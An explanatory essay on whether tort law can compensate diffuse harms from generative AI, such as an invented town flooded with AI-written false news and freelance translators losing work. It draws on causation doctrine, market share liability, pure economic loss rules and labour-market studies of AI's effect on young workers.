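# Liability for diffuse AI harms that cannot be traced to one model

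## What makes a harm diffuse, and what a claimant must normally prove

In civil law, liability is a duty to pay for harm done to someone else. In an ordinary claim, the claimant must show that a person or firm did something wrong, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the wrong caused the harm. A harm is diffuse when many sources produce it together and nobody can show that any one of them caused a given loss. American courts have struggled with this problem since at least the 1970s, in cases over drugs, herbicides and other products that several companies made. Generative AI raises the same problem because several companies now sell models that do much the same work, and others publish theirs for anyone to copy.

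Two invented cases show the difficulty. In the first, thousands of false news stories spread through a town in the weeks before a vote, including reports that a candidate is under arrest and that the polling places have moved. People who have covered their tracks used several AI models to write the stories, and nothing in the text shows which model produced which story. Some residents stay home on voting day, a candidate narrowly loses, and the town hall pays for a campaign of corrections.

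In the other case, a thousand freelance translators earn their living from contracts, manuals and web pages. Over two years their clients turn to AI, each using whichever model is cheapest at the time. The clients stop sending the translators work without giving them notice.

Both cases resemble recent news reports. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported on sites of unknown origin that targeted key US House races and appeared in ChatGPT's answers. Who or what wrote the sites' articles is a separate question. For translators, the data firm Vollna analyzed more than 2.2 million projects on the freelance platform Upwork in 2025 and found a 20% fall in translation postings, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on the freelance market.

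### What a claimant must prove

In common-law countries, the most general ground for such a claim is negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, that the claimant suffered a loss of a kind courts recognise, and that the breach caused the loss. The law also requires a close enough connection between the breach and the loss. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explained this last requirement to 199 American mock jurors as a question of whether the harm was foreseeable.

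The defendant must be a person or a company, since an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault or pay damages. Jurors do not find this obvious. In one study, about 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI system. When the researchers then told them that the system could not bear fault, they often shifted part of that blame to the victim or the user rather than to the company that had deployed it.

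A claimant must prove their case on the balance of probabilities, which American courts call the preponderance of the evidence. This means showing that their claim is more likely than not to be true, a probability above 50%. A claimant who proves causation to 51% recovers the whole loss, but at 49% recovers nothing.

The usual test for causation is but-for causation: the defendant's conduct did not cause the loss if the loss would have happened without it. The careless part of the conduct must also have made the difference, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Suppose a developer carelessly skipped some safety tests and its model then gave someone dangerous advice. The claimant must show that the tests would have led the developer to, for instance, hold the model back or add a safeguard. In the flooded town, a claimant who blames a developer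 for lacking a filter against fake news would have to show that the filter would have stopped these stories.

For harms that affect many people at once, lawyers also distinguish general causation from specific causation. General causation is proof that a kind of product or activity can and does cause a kind of harm, whoever supplied it. Specific causation is proof that it caused this claimant's loss. A population study can establish that a chemical causes cancer without establishing that it caused a particular claimant's cancer.

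Most of the first large batch of injury suits over AI models do not raise the question of whose model was involved. In the cases that Ramakrishnan lists, such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, a known person used a known chatbot. The parties can still dispute duty, breach and whether the conversations led to the injury.

### Three gaps in proof

Proof of causation for a diffuse harm can fail at three different points. These failures are easy to confuse, partly because a single case can involve more than one.

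Sometimes the claimant knows what kind of thing caused the harm but not whose it was. The classic example is the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans sued seven chemical companies that together had made over 99% of it. The federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York set out in *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* (1984) what a single veteran would ordinarily have to prove against a given manufacturer: that the veteran was injured, that Agent Orange caused the injury, that the manufacturer had breached a duty, and that the Agent Orange in question came from that manufacturer. The veterans conceded that none of them could prove the last of these. The drums had carried numbers identifying the manufacturer, but in Vietnam the military emptied them into large tanks and mixed the contents.

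AI output gets mixed in much the same way once people copy and repost it. Ramakrishnan points out that the difficulty is greater with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer that runs its model for customers on its own computers can log how they use it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy, the victims will often struggle to show that this model was involved. That gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open-weight release, the riskier kind, although under a negligence rule a court may find the release itself careless.

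Much of the writing on AI liability addresses a different uncertainty, which is how to divide the blame along one supply chain. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies the training data, a second trains the model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it, and a user then does harm with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise gives the spread of responsibility across developers, application builders, deployers and users as a reason to doubt whether existing liability law is suitable. In these cases, everyone in the chain contributed to the same output. In the flooded town, there are several complete chains, and most of them had no part in any given story.

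Sometimes the victim is unknown. There may then be strong evidence of general causation but not of specific causation. In another part of *In re Agent Orange* (1984), Judge Jack Weinstein gave the example of ten manufacturers who expose 10 million people to a product. Doctors would expect 1,000 cancers of a certain type in that population without the product, but they find 1,100. The product probably caused 100 cancers, but nobody can say which. The chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is 100 in 1,100, or about 9%, so all 1,100 patients would lose on the balance of probabilities.

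The general formula is short. If a population would have suffered E losses anyway and in fact suffered N, the chance that the product caused a given loss, with no other evidence to go on, is (N − E)/N. That exceeds one half only when N is more than twice E. Say that 100 of the thousand translators would have lost their main client in any case, and that after the arrival of AI 150 do. The chance for each is 50 in 150, one third, and nobody recovers. If 210 lose their client, the chance is 110 in 210, or 52%. Now all 210 can recover in full, including the 100 whom AI did not hurt. (This is on the more generous view of the standard, which Weinstein preferred for mass exposure. On a stricter view, statistics alone are never enough, and each claimant needs some evidence particular to her own case.)

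Weinstein's solution was to try all the claims together. If each cancer caused $1 million in damage, the 1,100 patients would recover $100 million as a group, or about $90,000 each. However, the Agent Orange case settled, and he was discussing the law to judge whether the settlement was reasonable.

Translators have suffered large losses from causes other than AI, and the causes are hard to separate. 虎嗅网's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), a Chinese report on young translators, describes rates for written work falling from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less, and it blames the pandemic and the retreat of foreign firms from China as well as AI. Some displaced workers, however, do know why they lost work. 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) summarises a British survey of 549 illustrators, in which 46% said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI. A client's email saying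 so would be good evidence of specific causation. The survey also cautioned against attributing all of the illustrators' troubles to AI, because the economy was weak and creative budgets had long been squeezed.

The last possibility is that the harm exists only in the aggregate. Even if everyone knows who did what, the result might have been the same without any one contributor. If one model's stories were removed from the flooded town, the residents might be just as confused. Each developer could then truthfully say that its model made no difference, and but-for causation would fail against every one of them. A tool that matched each story to its model would identify every source but would not answer this objection.

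Courts have long had an answer for the simplest case, in which two forces are at work and either alone would have caused the harm. The Restatement of Torts, an influential American summary of case law, let a jury treat negligence behind one of the forces as a "substantial factor" in the harm. The case is harder when no contribution is either necessary or sufficient. If a committee approves a dangerous plan by nine votes to none when five would have carried it, no single vote was necessary or sufficient, yet it would be strange to conclude that nobody's vote was a cause. *Unnecessary and Insufficient Factual Causes* (2023) argues that case law has long recognised causes of this type, and that the UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Financial Conduct Authority v. Arch Insurance* (2021). *Arch* was a dispute over insurance cover, though, so it is weaker support for making a software company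 pay damages. The article also separates the question of factual cause from how far a legal rule reaches and what remedy follows.

### The two hunters

The best-known exception to the ordinary rules covers harm from an unknown source. On 20 November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. When a bird rose between them, Tice and Simonson both fired in Summers's direction from 75 yards. One pellet lodged in his eye and another in his lip. Most of the damages were for the eye injury, and the pellet that caused it could have come from only one of the two guns.

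Both hunters had been careless. But if we know only that the shot came from one gun or the other, the chance for each is 50%, which is not "more likely than not". Under the ordinary rules, Summers would lose against both. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California avoided this by reversing the burden of proof, leaving it to the hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can". Neither could, so each was liable for the whole damage. Under this rule, called alternative liability, when one of a few wrongdoers must have caused the loss, each has to disprove causation or pay.

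The drawback is that a defendant may have to pay for an injury he did not inflict. The Agent Orange court saw a conflict between two basic principles: victims of wrongdoing should be compensated, and nobody should be liable for harm he did not cause. The conflict is tolerable in the two-hunter case because both men were at fault towards Summers, both were in court, and one of them certainly shot him.

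In the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over harm from DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had given to her mother and other pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made DES, but only five were before the court. If every company was equally likely to have made the pills her mother took, the chance that the maker was among those five was 2.5%. The court thought it unfair to make each of the five prove that it had not made the pills, when quite possibly none of them had and the real maker might escape liability. It therefore declined to apply the hunters' rule unchanged and developed market share liability from it, under which each maker pays according to its share of sales.

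They did reject another of the companies' arguments, that the burden can shift only to defendants who know more than the claimant, because the hunters had been no better placed than Summers to say whose pellet it was. An AI developer that keeps no records could not rely on that argument either, at least in California.

AI developers could resemble either the two hunters or the two hundred drug companies. Ramakrishnan describes a frontier that a handful of firms dominate, which seems closer to the hunters' case, but the number of altered copies of open-weight models has no such limit. Alternative liability also requires every defendant to have been careless, and a developer with reasonable safeguards was not. The burden of proving causation does not shift unless the claimant proves a breach against each defendant.

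### Who bears the missing share

When several defendants are liable, a court must decide how much the claimant can collect from each. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the two main answers with a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, defendant A 1%, and defendant B 98%. The court first deducts the victim's share, which leaves $99,000.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so A owes $1,000 and B owes $98,000. If B is bankrupt, the victim gets only $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from A, who must then try to recover $98,000 from B. The rule determines who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay or cannot be found. In the flooded town, the people behind the stories have vanished, so joint and several liability could make one solvent developer pay for the entire loss, while several liability could leave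 the town to bear most of it.

Many American states use a compromise in which a defendant can owe the full damages only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, commonly 50% or 51%. For a diffuse harm, this would usually amount to several liability, because none of the many contributors is likely to reach half.

### Which gaps the two cases have

In the example of the town flooded with false stories, the main problem is that the source is unknown. The candidate and the town hall know how they were harmed and that false stories caused it, but not which models wrote the stories. The aggregate problem also arises if, without any one of those models, the others would have misled the town just as well.

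The translators mostly have the opposite problem. Each client knows which model it paid for, so a court could often identify the source by asking. But the court would not know which of the thousand translators lost work to AI and which lost it to a weak economy or a client's budget cuts. The translators also face the aggregate problem, since a client without one cheap model might have bought another.

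Market share liability and most related rules were designed for cases where the claimant can prove that a product harmed her but not who made it. The town might be able to prove that a product harmed it, but on present evidence most of the translators could not.

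## Measuring how much lost work and false content AI has caused

A court would have to know how many of the thousand translators lost work because of AI before it could compensate them as a group. For this it needs the attributable fraction, the share of all losses of a given kind that would not have occurred without the cause in question. As in the cancer example, the fraction is (N − E)/N, where N is the total number of losses and E is the number that would have happened anyway.

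Suppose 1,000 people in an occupation lose their jobs in a year, and 800 of those jobs would have been lost even without AI. The attributable fraction is 200 in 1,000, or 20%, so no worker can show that AI was the more likely cause, although AI caused 200 of the job losses. Some courts would ask for a "doubling of risk", which means an attributable fraction of one half. If a court tried the claims together, as Weinstein proposed, and each worker had lost $50,000, AI's share of the $50 million total would be $10 million.

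Finding N only requires counting. E is much harder to find because nobody can observe the same year without AI, and an error of one eighth in E changes AI's part of the damages by half. If the true E is 900, AI's part falls to $5 million, and if it is 700, AI's part rises to $15 million.

Economists usually estimate E from a comparison group of workers whom AI should have affected less but who otherwise faced the same economy. Most of the disagreement over AI and jobs is about whether the comparison group did face the same economy.

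### Jobs that young workers did not get

The best-known estimate comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed American payroll records from ADP, a payroll provider. Their main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They scored each occupation by how far a language model could do or speed up its tasks, and sorted the occupations into five groups.

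Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed occupations now have 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 they started with). Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

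Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of job losses across the economy. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

They also find that the gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, while the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* reports something similar: fewer people were moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, and layoffs were not the main reason for the decline. This complicates a lawsuit, because someone who was never hired, unlike a dismissed worker, usually can't name the job she lost and may not know that it ever existed.

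The first version, in August 2025, reported a headline decline of 13% after adjusting for shocks to each firm. The revised version leads with the simple comparison instead. On that measure, the gap was 15% in the July 2025 data, so it has widened by four points in about a year. Summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the firm-adjusted estimates still point the same way but now depend more on how one sets up the calculation.

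The 19% figure measures how many jobs are missing for any reason, but the court needs the share of those missing jobs that AI caused, so 19% is the wrong value for the attributable fraction in the formula. The gap can also overstate how many jobs are missing. If two groups each have 1,000 young workers, one exposed to AI and one not, and 50 people move from the exposed group to the other, the groups then have 950 and 1,050 workers. That is a gap of about 10%, although the exposed group lost only 5% of its jobs and nobody is out of work.

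### Other explanations for the gap

Several things besides AI affected office work after 2021. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Remote work made it easier to send jobs abroad and perhaps harder to train beginners. Students who had spent part of their education at home were looking for their first jobs.

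Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations one at a time, starting from a regression in which young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. To test over-hiring, they dropped computer occupations and then technology firms, which hardly changed the result. To test interest rates, they controlled for how strongly each occupation reacts to them, and the relative fall was 17.8 points. Their measure of that reaction predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may fit office work badly. To test offshoring and remote work, they looked separately at jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and found that the more exposed of these jobs still grew more slowly.

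Education is the exception. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate by about half, to 9.1 points. With education, interest rates and remote work all in the model, it is 8.0 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Which estimate is better depends on why education makes a difference. If the pandemic damaged the skills of new graduates, education is a rival cause and the smaller estimate is better. But language models are good at the written, codified knowledge that universities teach, and if that is the reason, controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured.

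The clearest evidence in the payroll data that AI reduced young workers' employment is that the effect depended on how people used AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people commonly had Claude do the task, by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in that use, but did not fall where they commonly used it for help. Interest rates give no reason to expect this difference.

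The timing is harder to reconcile with the AI explanation. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and their relative position began to slide in mid-2020. According to the paper, it has fallen about 30 points since that peak. Of those, 13 only reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022 and took the exposed occupations below where they had been in 2018 and 2019.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, put more weight on the decline before ChatGPT's release. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate how likely workers in each of 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits. In exposed groups, this risk began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after the release, the opposite of what one would expect if the release had caused the rise. The risk also tracked the Federal Reserve's interest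 rate. Their model produced a large and highly significant "AI effect" when they left the interest rate out, but exposure to AI after the release added almost no explanatory power once they controlled for the rate.

The two teams' findings on how much interest rates explain range from nothing to nearly everything, partly because they studied different people. Only people who have lost a job can claim unemployment insurance, while most of the gap in the payroll data comes from people who were never hired. Frank and colleagues recognised this, so they also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates, again starting before ChatGPT. But they accept that employers may hire according to what they expect AI to do, which makes any single starting date unreliable.

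*You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, comes closest to explicitly dividing lost work among its causes. In government employment records, Tucker found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most AI-exposed fifth of industry-and-state groups over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to interest rates. The rest includes any effects of remote work, schooling and other factors as well as AI, and nobody has yet separated them. Tucker, too, found signs that some of the trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic.

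Earlier recessions give a further reason for caution. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied the same exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. They compared young workers with older ones, in exposed industries and in others. The relative decline for young workers in exposed industries was about 16% in the recent period, compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–2009 recession. Employers therefore seem to have cut back on beginners in these industries before, for other reasons. However, exposed industries also shed older workers in the two earlier episodes, and show no clear sign of having done so this time.

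The choice of data matters about as much as any of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the 2022–2024 gap between the most and least exposed young workers at 13.2% in the ADP records. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, the gap was 2.2%, and the margin of error included zero. A defendant's expert would first point out that ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations.

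### Did the firms that use AI cut the jobs?

All the studies so far infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do. A more direct test is to ask which employers use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) did this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. It covered 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, accountants and software developers, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. Changes in interest rates or a general fall in demand should have affected both groups alike.

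They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Young workers in exposed occupations had fared worse in Denmark too, but the firms that had adopted chatbots were not the cause. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired as many young people as other workplaces did. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports similar results for France. Permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, but total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

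This is probably the best evidence against a large effect, but it has limits. The Danish records end in December 2024, and both the models and the American gap have grown since. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses harm that passes between firms. If an agency that uses AI takes customers from one that doesn't, the second agency lays people off, and the comparison would count those job losses as evidence in AI's favour. The translators are an extreme case, because the clients who adopted AI were never their employers. The evidence is also mixed. As Meng and Chen note, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that American firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of juniors, while Baird and colleagues (2026) linked the use of a coding assistant to more hiring of entry-level engineers.

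Other studies have not found an effect on unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026. Fairlie and Wu reasoned that this might be the first summer in which enough employers used AI for an effect to be visible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* draws a similar conclusion because unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees. Many people without degrees also do work exposed to AI, which weakens that inference. In the payroll data, the gap also appears among occupations that employ few graduates.

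A finding of "no effect" would help a defendant only if it were precise. Meng and Chen (2026) checked whether it is in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule*. American workers say that AI saves them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their working hours. In the worst case, employers would turn every saved hour into lost employment, eliminating 14 to 22 jobs in every thousand. Under the assumptions of their model, each unit of work time spent with AI would then reduce employment by 0.36 units. One of the main studies that found no effect is compatible with a reduction of up to 0.39 units, and another with up to 0.45, so neither can exclude even the worst case. People have used AI for too little of the working day for surveys of this size to detect the difference.

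Even a precise study would measure the net change in employment, whereas a court needs to know how many people were displaced. If AI eliminates 300 jobs in an occupation and creates 100 others, the figures show a net loss of 200, but 300 people have lost their jobs. None of these sources describes the thousand translators well, because they are freelancers and payroll records cover employees.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

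The share of job cuts that employers attribute to AI looks like a ready-made attributable fraction. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas collects American employers' announcements of job cuts and their stated reasons. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) says employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 and 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese article, reports that employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, to AI. They attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the year so far, or 21%, and 214,218 since 2023. Employers blamed another third of the November cuts on market and economic conditions, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026).

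That 21% is close to the 20% in the example of the thousand workers, but it's a different kind of number. Only the reasons that employers picked separate AI's effect from that of interest rates, offshoring or over-hiring. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts that they would have made anyway because of weak results or earlier over-hiring. The but-for question is whether the cuts would have happened without AI, and a reason chosen for investors doesn't answer it. The monthly figures also swing sharply. November's AI total was more than 16 times October's, and AI's real effect on work can hardly have grown that much in a month.

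The count can be too low as well as too high. It covers only announced cuts to existing jobs, so it leaves out reduced hiring, where the payroll studies find the gap, and freelancers whose clients stop contacting them. An announcement is still useful evidence of specific causation for the workers it covers, much as a client's email would be for a translator.

### Three quantities for false content

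The town flooded with false content has to prove that the content affected what people believe, how they vote or what they spend. That effect is easy to confuse with two other measurements, which are how much content is synthetic (produced by AI) and how much of the synthetic content is false.

Suppose that 10,000 articles about the town circulate in the month before the vote, and that AI wrote half of them. Most of those 5,000 are harmless match reports, property listings and summaries of council meetings, but 300 (6%) are false. People wrote another 200 false articles. AI therefore wrote 60% of the false articles, compared with 50% of all articles.

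Neither figure is the attributable fraction, because some of the lies would have appeared without AI. If the people behind the campaign would have written 100 of the 300 stories themselves, the town would have seen 300 false articles without AI instead of 500. The attributable fraction is then 200 in 500, or 40%. This is a fraction of articles, and AI's share of the damage may be different. If one human-written rumour reached every household and the AI stories reached almost nobody, that share is close to zero.

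Few measurements exist of how much lost work and false content AI has caused. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail was well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious these harms are remained limited. Detection software can estimate, with some error, what share of a collection of articles is AI-generated, but it can't determine whether an article is true. Someone has to check the claims, and fact-checkers tend to choose stories that are already spreading, so the articles they check are a poor sample of everything AI writes.

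The evidence that AI content can persuade people is stronger than the evidence that it has changed any particular outcome. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence. Such experiments can show a causal effect because the researchers decide who reads what. In court, this finding helps the town prove that synthetic stories can mislead people. But it also means that a machine-written story does no more damage than a human-written one. AI mainly adds volume and lowers cost, so the town has to show how many stories there would have been without it.

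Using an experiment to estimate how false stories affected an election takes several more steps. Suppose 20,000 people in the town supported the losing candidate, 30% of them saw a false story, and 5% of those stayed home because of it. The candidate would have lost 300 votes. If the figures for exposure and effect could each be twice as high or half as high, the loss could be anywhere from 75 to 1,200 votes. If the candidate lost by 200 votes, the stories could have decided the election or fallen well short of doing so.

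News reports from the 2026 US elections do not provide those figures. Huo's report on sites that posed as local news did not establish how many voters read them, or how many of those readers voted differently because of them. Fraud is easier to measure, because a victim who sends money to a scammer using a cloned voice has a bank record of the loss and can usually say what persuaded her. The town hall likewise knows what it spent on corrections and why, and is missing only the number of stories it would have had to correct anyway.

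### Whether a court has a number to multiply

General causation is easier to prove for false content than for lost work. Researchers can test persuasion by experiment, and in some documented frauds few steps separate the fake from the loss. Nobody has measured lost work by withholding AI from half of an economy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet definitively answer whether AI caused the gap they found. A court might still accept that some people have lost work because of AI, since employers and clients have said so, but those statements don't establish how many.

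Data on the size of the harm are better for lost work than for false content. Payroll records provide a monthly count, and researchers have at least debated what to subtract from it. Suppose a class of young workers proves that 1,000 jobs are missing from occupations exposed to AI. Their expert would attribute the whole gap to AI and say that education is merely the route by which AI acts. The developers' expert would use the model with every control, which leaves 8.0 of the 17.9 points, and attribute only 450 jobs to AI. A more aggressive expert for the developers would use Brynjolfsson and colleagues' alternative sample, of firms present since 2021, where the same controls leave 5.1 of 19.3 points, and attribute only 260. Either of the developers' experts could add that zero is within the margin of error. At $50,000 a job, damages would be $50 million, $22.5 million, $13 million or nothing,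 and a judge would not yet find much reason in the data to prefer one of these figures.

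## Whether the law treats these harms as injuries at all

American courts can relax the proof of causation they require, but mostly for claimants who have already shown that someone did wrong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could show directly that the extra dose had caused it. As Ramakrishnan recounts, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a court may conclude that the negligence caused it.

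This reasoning applies only when there is a negligent act and a recognised injury, and the translators and the flooded town may have neither. Even an exact count of the jobs that AI displaced would be useless in court if the law does not treat losing work to AI as an injury.

### Lost income by itself

If a careless driver breaks a translator's arm, she can recover damages for the income she loses as well as for the injury. If the driver instead hits a power line and her clients' offices close for a week, she may lose the same income but usually has no claim. Lawyers call this second loss pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. In negligence, people generally owe strangers no duty to avoid causing it.

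Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with two famous American cases, though the rule is much older. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the firm that had chartered the ship could not use it during the repairs. The firm recovered nothing because the propeller belonged to someone else. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved the books of an insolvent company, and a lender that relied on those books lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim, fearing "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", but he let the lender try to prove fraud. The main exceptions are for people in a special relationship with the defendant, such as those who have a contract with it or whom it invited to rely on its work.

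Cardozo's worry applies well to lost work. Translators who earn less also spend less, so their landlords and accountants lose income too, and liability has no obvious stopping point.

Another reason for the rule is that one person's economic loss is often someone else's gain. Suppose a client who used to pay a translator $500 for a manual now pays $50 for an AI translation. The translator loses $500, but the client saves $450, the developer receives $50, and the translator has a few days free for other work. If a fire destroyed $500 of her equipment, nobody would gain. This difference explains why judges see less reason to deter the loss of income than the loss of equipment.

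The developers have no contract with the thousand translators and never invited them to rely on anything, so the rule applies to the translators. It also applies to the town hall, because the money spent on corrections is pure economic loss. The EU's revised product liability rules do not cover pure economic loss either.

### Losing customers to a rival

Even if a court made an exception and allowed the translators to claim for lost income, they would still have to say what the developers did wrong.

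English judges faced a similar complaint in 1410, when two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school there had forced them to cut their fees. The court held that they had no claim for their lost income because the rival had done nothing unlawful. The principle holds even when a competitor means to cause the loss. In *Mogul Steamship v. McGregor* (1892), a group of shipping lines cut their rates to drive another line out of the China tea trade. The House of Lords found no wrong because the group had not used unlawful means such as fraud or violence.

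AI developers might sometimes use unlawful means. A translator may have a copyright claim if a developer trained its model on her work without permission. But that claim is about copying, and she has to own the copyright to bring it. American law specifically allows a client to own a commissioned translation from the start if both sides agree in writing.

When a model works as intended, it is hard to say what duty was breached. Products liability, the law on defective goods, doesn't help much because it concentrates on defects, as *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains. An accurate translation model has no relevant defect. A defect would probably help translators who lost clients to it, since clients who received bad translations might come back.

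The translators could, in principle, argue instead that the developers should never have released the models. Ramakrishnan argues that a court can find the release itself negligent if a product's risks are unreasonable, and cites a Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), about selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. But a court would weigh the harm against the benefits, and the two are hard to separate here because the same cheap, fast translation that benefits clients takes work from the translators.

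### Claims that displaced workers do have

Some workers who lose their jobs to AI have narrower claims, usually against an employer or client. The federal WARN Act requires most employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and an employer that doesn't can owe up to 60 days' pay and benefits. The Act does not cover freelancers, but a translator whose contract requires a month's notice can sue a client who doesn't give it. Neither claim compensates the worker for the lost career. An employer that gives proper notice may generally replace its staff with software, unless a contract or union agreement prevents it.

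Discrimination law restricts how an employer chooses whom to hire or dismiss. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists bias in automated decisions and economic harm from automation as separate categories of harm. A translator has a recognised injury if a screening program rejects her because of her race, but not if a translation program replaces her, unless her employer picked her for dismissal on a forbidden ground. The software company can sometimes be a defendant. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could proceed against a maker of screening software.

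The young workers in the American payroll data appear to be losing out because they are beginners, but the federal law against age discrimination protects only people aged 40 or over. Some states protect younger adults, though an employer could reply that it was selecting for experience.

### Falsehoods that name nobody

The law treats two false stories in the flooded town very differently. One says that a candidate is under arrest, and the other says that the polling places have moved.

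The story about the arrest could be defamation. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) lists what an American claimant must show: a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to someone else, fault, and damages. The statement must also be about the claimant. The candidate can meet that requirement, but residents cannot, because the story about the polling places was not about any one of them.

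A resident might claim fraud instead, since she relied on the story and went to the wrong place. But fraud claims normally compensate people for lost money, and she lost a vote. Election laws may provide other remedies. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the US Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state could ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. Such a ban would most obviously apply to people who meant to deceive, but in the flooded town those people can no longer be found.

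The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits which false statements American courts and legislatures can penalize. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, and refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected. A law that made developers pay for all false content, whether or not it defrauded or defamed anyone, would probably fail for the same reason.

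Even the candidate would have difficulty winning, because *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases require a public figure to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A developer that never saw the story could hardly have known it was false, so the candidate would have to argue that the company was reckless in how it built the model or that it ignored earlier complaints.

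*Sullivan* rests on the idea that people will avoid saying true things if every error can ruin them. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* says this danger is arguably greater for AI developers than for newspapers, because a newspaper can check every sentence before publication and a developer can't. That is a fair point about the burden of liability, but it could also support a claimant, who might argue that a company selling billions of unchecked statements should take more care in designing the system that produces them.

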